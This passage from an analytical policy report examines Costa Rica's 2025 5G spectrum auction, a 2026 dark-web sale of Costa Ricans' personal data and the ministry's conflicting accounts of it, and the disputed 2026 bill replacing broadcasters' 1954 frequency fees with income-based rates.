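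Glenn Fallas Fallas, SUTEL's director of quality, had explained the design in *Subasta 5G en Costa Rica* (2023), while the rules were still a draft. He said the government's main aim was to promote infrastructure rather than raise revenue, so the price of each block would stay fixed. If the companies wanted more blocks than were available, they would compete by promising more access units.

That competition never happened. SUTEL's *Acta sobre procedimiento concursal de la Fase Número Uno de la Subasta* (2025) shows that Claro bid 45 seconds after the opening and Liberty about 12 minutes later. Together they wanted eight of the 12 blocks at 3500 MHz and both blocks at 2300 MHz, so there were enough blocks for both companies. A second round brought no further bids, and the phase was over by 9:45. The state received the minimum price and the minimum number of access units. Bidding first only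 gave Claro priority in choosing specific frequencies.

The draft rules reserved the 700 MHz obligations for 134 priority districts, where a company would have had to complete 60% of its installations in the first year and the rest in the second. The final schedule is much slower, with 61 of 305 units due in the first year and the last in the fourth. The deadline for 3500 MHz was extended from three years to six, while the one for 2300 MHz was shortened. The government gave up revenue for coverage, but it also doubled the time companies had to deliver in the band it had intended for the areas with the most urgent need.

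### Was the spectrum cheap?

Critics of the price can point to 2017, when Costa Rica sold 70 MHz of mobile spectrum for about US$43 million, or some US$614,000 per MHz. In 2025 the national phase brought in US$32.5 million for 1,140 MHz, but most of that was at 26 GHz, which is worth very little per MHz and makes the average misleading. Excluding that band, the two companies paid US$31.7 million for 340 MHz, or about US$93,000 per MHz, roughly 15% of the 2017 price.

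The comparison is still imperfect. The 2017 spectrum lay between 1800 and 2100 MHz, bands that suited the phones and networks people already had. Much of the 2025 spectrum was at 3500 MHz, where signals don't reach as far, so a company needs more sites. The obligations also lower the price, because a company will pay less for a licence that requires it to build in places with few customers.

These differences probably don't account for the whole gap. At 700 MHz, which is well suited to wide coverage, the companies paid only about a quarter of the 2017 price per MHz. They also paid less because SUTEL deliberately set low base prices and no one had to bid against anyone else.

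Whether this was a good trade depends on what the obligations add. GSMA (2025), the mobile industry's association, puts 4G coverage at 98% of the population and says the larger remaining problem is people who have coverage but don't use it. New towers do little for someone who can't afford a phone or doesn't know how to use one. They help more in districts with poor signal and for services that need 5G speeds.

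### The regional phase and the withdrawal

The regional phase was for smaller companies that wanted to serve particular cantons. Four rural electricity cooperatives and one company, Ring Centrales de Costa Rica, bid for spectrum in 31 cantons. They offered US$1,563,055 in total and 200 access units, according to SUTEL's *Acta sobre procedimiento concursal de la Fase Número Dos de la Subasta* (2025). The terms for the 700 MHz band added 69 units, in a specified district of each canton. SUTEL set lower prices in less developed cantons. A 700 MHz block cost US$14,952 in Matina, on the Caribbean coast, and US$22,471 in Santa Ana, a wealthy suburb of San José.

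SUTEL recommended the awards on 30 January 2025, and the government accepted them all on 24 April, two years to the day after deciding to hold the tender. On 3 June one of the cooperatives, Coopealfaroruiz, withdrew. It had won frequencies in Grecia and San Ramón, northwest of San José, but an internal study found that the project would raise its debt level from 5% to more than 60%.

Its bid had been only US$110,142, so the cost of building and running a network evidently made the project unaffordable. This supports the government's decision to keep spectrum cheap, since a high price would have left bidders with even less to build with. But it also shows that cheap spectrum is not enough to get a network built.

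Only part of the spectrum that Coopealfaroruiz gave up went to another operator. Coopelesca, a neighbouring cooperative, had wanted four 700 MHz blocks in San Ramón but received three because Coopealfaroruiz had bid about two minutes earlier. Coopelesca agreed to take the fourth for another US$19,461. In its *Recomendación para la aplicación de la cláusula 75 del Pliego de Condiciones* (2025), the regulator SUTEL asked the government to approve the change. Nobody took over the 700 MHz blocks in Grecia.

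### The rollout

In late July 2025, the Comptroller General approved the contracts of the six remaining winners, two national and four regional, as Convergencialatina's *5G contracts progress as ICE raises additional concerns* (2025) reported. ICE was trying to enter the market another way, through an agreement with RACSA to provide 5G service, and planned to go to court if SUTEL did not approve the agreement.

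Claro and Liberty each have to install 363 access units in the first year and 718 by the end of the second. The regional operators need only one unit in each band in the first year and can leave the rest until the sixth. If the first year runs from the approval of the contracts, Claro's and Liberty's first targets were due around the middle of 2026.

Whether the companies can build what they promised depends partly on local permits. Fallas Fallas named slow paperwork as the main challenge for 5G in 2023. Law 10.216, which GSMA counts among the country's recent achievements, is meant to encourage the construction of telecommunications infrastructure. The number of Costa Ricans who could use 5G in 2026 is uncertain, because GSMA's figure of 98% is for 4G and the contracts establish only what the companies have promised to build.

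## Data security and the fees charged to broadcasters

In September 2026, someone offered a database of Costa Ricans' personal data for sale online, and Bogantes and her ministry gave different accounts of how the authorities had responded. Around the same time, she was defending a bill on broadcasters' fees. Television stations pay about 120,000 colones (roughly 260 dollars) a year for their frequencies, and the bill would make them pay a share of their income instead.

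### The 2022 attacks and the cybersecurity strategy

Ransomware is software that encrypts an organisation's files so that criminals can demand money to unlock them. In April 2022 a group called Conti used it against the Finance Ministry, which had to shut down its tax and customs systems. Conti then attacked other public bodies. President Alvarado Quesada refused to pay. Chaves declared a national emergency when he took office in May, and at the end of that month another attack hit the social security fund, which runs the public hospitals. Bogantes joined the ministry later and inherited the job of rebuilding the state's defences.

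*Costa Rica's national cybersecurity strategy 2023-2027*, from MICITT, succeeds a strategy for 2017 to 2021. It covers the ministry's leadership, the legal framework, critical infrastructure, training and international cooperation. Its most concrete proposal is a national security operations centre, SOC-CR, whose staff would watch networks for signs of intrusion, ideally early enough to stop attackers before they lock files. The ministry also planned to train nearly 26,000 people in cybersecurity awareness and to hold 40 activities on cyber diplomacy and security. Both targets measure activity, so meeting them would not show that institutions' servers are protected.

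The ministry's National Cybersecurity Directorate is operating, and it found the database offered for sale in 2026. It is less clear whether SOC-CR operates as planned, or how many people have finished the training. The 5G decree of August 2023 was also a security measure, but it restricts which suppliers phone companies can use and does not protect databases in banks or public offices.

Costa Rica receives more than 300 million attempted cyberattacks in half a year, according to El Financiero's *Nueva amenaza cibernética en Costa Rica*. That number is a poor measure of the damage because it doesn't show how many attempts succeeded.

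### The database offered for sale

The Directorate found the offer on the dark web on 12 September 2026. A user called "Jarol1488" wanted US$2,500 for the database and claimed that it held more than 500 million records, as León reported in *Micitt se niega a revelar cómo obtuvo base de datos de ticos* (2026). The records supposedly included salaries, home addresses, phone numbers, email addresses and photographs. The seller also claimed to have information on President Fernández, according to Murillo's *Investigan posible filtración en la dark web de millones de datos* (2026). La Nación cropped that part out of the image of the post it published in *Datos de miles de costarricenses aparecen en la ‘dark web’*.

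Costa Rica has about five million people, so 500 million records would mean roughly 100 per person. This is possible, since a database can hold many records about one person, but a seller has a reason to exaggerate the number.

On 14 September the ministry confirmed that part of a sample of 10,000 lines was real. It said this did not prove that the whole database was authentic, and that it was still checking the data's origin and scope, as Murillo reported in *Micitt* (2026). This caution was justified because the sample amounts to 0.002% of what the seller claimed to have, and the seller had chosen which lines to publish. But the people in those lines were already at risk, because a criminal who knows someone's salary and phone number can pose convincingly as that person's bank.

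The source of the data is still uncertain. The Central Bank ruled out any breach of its own systems, according to Araya's *“Parte de la información es real”, dice Micitt tras filtración masiva* (2026). La Nación later described the material as credit data, which could have come from a lender or a credit bureau. But many public and private bodies hold salary and address records, and no authority appears to have named the organisation responsible for the leaked data. The ministry has said that it knows the real identity of "Jarol1488".

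### Who bought the data?

On 29 September, Bogantes said on the radio programme *Nuestra Voz* that "we" had contacted the attacker days after the incident and, referring to the database, that "we managed to buy it from him". She then said that the government of Costa Rica had not done this and that "others" had reached the agreement. La Nación's *Viceministro contradice a ministra de Ciencia y Tecnología* quotes her.

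CR Hoy, an online newspaper, asked the ministry who these others were, who had negotiated and who had handed over the data. The ministry didn't identify anyone. It said that neither it nor the government had paid for the data or used public money to get it, and that Bogantes's words did not mean it had bought the database or held all of it. The ministry was still analysing the information and would then handle it under the rules for preserving evidence, León reported.

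This answer is partly consistent with the interview, since the ministry could truthfully say that it had paid nothing and did not have everything if a private party bought the data and passed some of it on. About 20 days after the interview, her vice minister, Alonso Zeledón Carazo, signed a response that is harder to reconcile with what Bogantes said. In it, the ministry categorically denied negotiating, paying or having the complete database. Bogantes had said that "we" contacted the attacker and that somebody reached an agreement with him. La Nación asked the ministry about the contradiction and had received no reply when it published its article on 4 November.

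If the ministry holds the whole database, it can identify and warn everyone in it. With only a part, it can't tell everyone else whether they are safe. Buying the data would not have solved the problem, because a seller can keep a copy and sell it again, and paying shows other thieves that Costa Rican data has a buyer. A criminal investigation may justify keeping the buyer's name secret, but it doesn't explain why the minister and her vice minister disagree about whether anyone negotiated.

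Whoever lost the data could face fines and lawsuits, as Casasola Calderón reported in *Filtración de datos en la dark web puede costar multas y demandas* (2026). The data protection agency, Prodhab, has opened three investigations related to the leak. The investigations will test a law whose sanctions Bogantes's ministry considered inadequate in 2024.

### What broadcasters pay, and the 2025 auction

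Radio and television stations hold concessions, as mobile operators do, but they pay under rules from 1954. The fees are fixed sums that lawmakers never adjusted for inflation. A long-wave radio station owes between 1,000 and 3,000 colones, depending on its power, and some private stations owe as little as 100, as León explained in *Esto pagarían las radios y televisoras si se aprueba el nuevo canon* (2026). Even the highest of these fees is less than seven dollars. Almost everyone in the dispute, including the broadcasters, agrees that the fees are out of date.

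The Chaves government tried two ways of raising more money. In July 2024 it sent the legislature a bill, file 24.461, to replace the fixed fees. This is the bill that deputies debated in 2026, and it predates Fernández's government. In late 2025, the Chaves government and SUTEL auctioned AM, FM and television frequencies. The auction decided who would hold each frequency, whereas a fee is only a recurring charge on the holder, so a station that could not afford the auction price risked losing its frequency.

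Base prices ran from US$9,600 for an AM frequency to US$1.6 million for a national television frequency. Concession holders and regional media objected that smaller operators could not compete on those terms, and the auction drew only 25 bids.

The Constitutional Chamber suspended the broadcasting auction on 26 November 2025 and later annulled it. The judges found that it gave decisive weight to money without adequately protecting the diversity of media and content, according to *Resumen del entorno propicio* (2026), a report on conditions for civil society in Costa Rica. They gave the government three months to correct the faults and start a new process. The government had already put another public aim ahead of revenue in its 5G auction in January 2025, which makes the design of the broadcasting auction harder to excuse.

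### What the bill would charge

The new fee would depend on a station's gross annual income from the use of its frequencies, before it deducts any expenses. These are the brackets in the version that deputies approved on 27 August 2026, as Herrera set them out in *Congreso aprueba, en primer debate, actualización de canon para uso de radiofrecuencias* (2026):

| Gross annual income (colones) | Radio | Television |
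|---|---|---|
| Up to 61,152,130 | Exempt | Exempt |
| 61,152,130 to 101,606,616 | 1.51% | 4.39% |
| 101,606,616 to 610,580,498 | 2.52% | 6.17% |
| Above 610,580,498 | 3.13% | 7.73% |

Each rate applies only to the income within its bracket, as in an ordinary income tax. Take a hypothetical television station with a gross income of 1,000 million colones, or about 2.1 million dollars:

- On the first 61.2 million it pays nothing.
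- On the next 40.5 million it pays 4.39%, or 1.8 million.
- On the next 509.0 million it pays 6.17%, or 31.4 million.
- On the remaining 389.4 million it pays 7.73%, or 30.1 million.

The total is 63.3 million colones, about 135,000 dollars. That is 6.3% of the station's income and more than 500 times the current fee. A radio station of the same size would pay 25.6 million colones. A small television station with an income of 100 million colones would pay 1.7 million, or 1.7% of its income.

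Basing the fee on gross income matters more than the top rate. If the larger television station has costs of 950 million colones, it makes 50 million before the fee and loses 13 million after it. A station that already loses money would also have to pay. The state benefits because gross income is harder to hide than profit, which a company can reduce on paper by inflating its expenses. Stations would have to keep separate accounts for broadcasting, and the Finance Ministry could audit them.

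Deputies softened the bill during the summer. In July the exemption ended at 34.9 million colones and the top bracket began at 452.5 million. The later version raised both thresholds but kept the same rates. The July text would exempt stations belonging to public universities and the Education Ministry, as well as some non-profit broadcasters. Religious groups would not have to count donations and offerings as income.

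That text also gives half of the revenue to Bogantes's ministry and half to a new fund for audiovisual production, which her vice ministry of telecommunications would manage. The ministry therefore has a financial interest in the bill. It would receive about 32 million colones a year from the larger station in the example, or 1.3% of the roughly 2.4 billion the ministry has left after salaries and transfers.

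### Teletica's warning and the minister's reply

Teletica, one of the country's main television broadcasters, led the opposition to the bill. In late August Rodolfo González, the director of its news programme, Telenoticias, told viewers that the bill endangered free television, as La Nación reported in *Director de Telenoticias anuncia que proyecto de gobierno ‘pone en peligro’*. Bogantes responded at a press conference in the presidential palace on 26 August, where she defended the progressive scale, denied that it threatened free television and said that fewer than 20% of television stations would reach the top rate of 7.73%, according to La Nación's *Paula Bogantes responde a Teletica por nuevo canon*.

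Her figure means that most stations would pay less than the number in the headlines, but it doesn't measure how many people watch each station. The few stations in the top bracket have the most income and probably much of the audience, so a fee that hurt only them could still change what most people watch. González also did not supply the evidence his claim needs. A station's ability to survive the fee depends on its profit margin, and a wealthy broadcaster might earn less rather than close.

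That evening Teletica (2026) argued in a written statement that defending free television also meant defending the public's right to a free and plural source of information. The company says it supports updating the fee if the rates have a technical basis. The broadcasters' chambers hold a similar position, as did a specialist in Herrera's *Canon propuesto para radiofrecuencias carece de fundamento técnico, asegura especialista* (2026). The demand for a technical basis is the critics' best argument. A rate of 7.73% looks like the result of a calculation, and the government should be able to show that calculation and estimate how many stations would close.

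Teletica would have to pay the fee, so it has a financial interest in the bill and strong reason to give critics more room than supporters. Its figures are reliable enough, since CR Hoy gives the same rates. Newspapers and websites also have a stake, because they compete with broadcasters for advertising and have an interest in how the government treats the press.

### Press freedom and the bill's status

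The Inter American Press Association and the Committee to Protect Journalists called the bill a serious threat to media pluralism and the public's right to information, as Campos reported in *13 diputados de oposición presentan consulta a Sala IV* (2026). The national broadcasters' chambers warned that some companies might go off the air. Abril Gordienko, an opposition deputy, accused the bill's supporters of sacrificing small media in their eagerness to attack certain actors. She also complained that the government wanted to charge a foreign gold-mining company a much lower rate than Costa Rican media.

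Nayuribe Guadamuz, a deputy of the governing party, replied that the bill sets what a station pays for a public resource, not what it may say. This is true of the fee, since the same formula applies to friendly and hostile stations and leaves officials little room to punish a critic. The penalties deserve more attention, because the bill adds fines and new grounds for revoking frequencies, as La Nación explained in *¿Cuánto pagarían radios y televisoras con el nuevo canon?*. Falling behind on the fee for two quarters in a row would count as a serious offence, so a station in financial trouble could also face penalties from the state it reports on.

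Costa Rica's recent record on press freedom explains why broadcasters don't take the government's assurances about the fee on trust, though it doesn't prove that the fee is intended as censorship. The country fell from 8th place in the World Press Freedom Index in 2022 to 36th in 2025, and *Resumen del entorno propicio* links the decline to complaints that often concerned the executive. In July 2025 the Constitutional Chamber ruled against two state bodies that had withdrawn advertising from a television programme after a satirical segment, calling the withdrawal indirect censorship.

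The bill passed the first of the two debates it needs on 27 July 2026, with 52 votes (Martínez, *Diputados aprueban nuevo canon para radio y televisión*, 2026). Ten deputies then referred it to the Constitutional Chamber. The National Liberation Party (PLN) sent a separate query about specific points but said it did not oppose the whole bill (Herrera, *PLN presenta una segunda consulta de constitucionalidad a proyecto de radiofrecuencias*, 2026). On 27 August deputies voted again in first debate and approved the version with the higher thresholds by 48 to 3. All but one of the PLN's deputies supported it.

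On 9 September, the day before the planned final vote, deputies from the PLN and two other opposition parties sent the bill back to the Chamber. Campos counted 13 deputies, while Martínez counted 16 in *Diputados de oposición consultan a Sala IV reforma al canon de radiofrecuencias* (2026). The referral stopped the vote, and neither a ruling nor a second debate appears to have followed. The 1954 fees remain in force until the bill becomes law.
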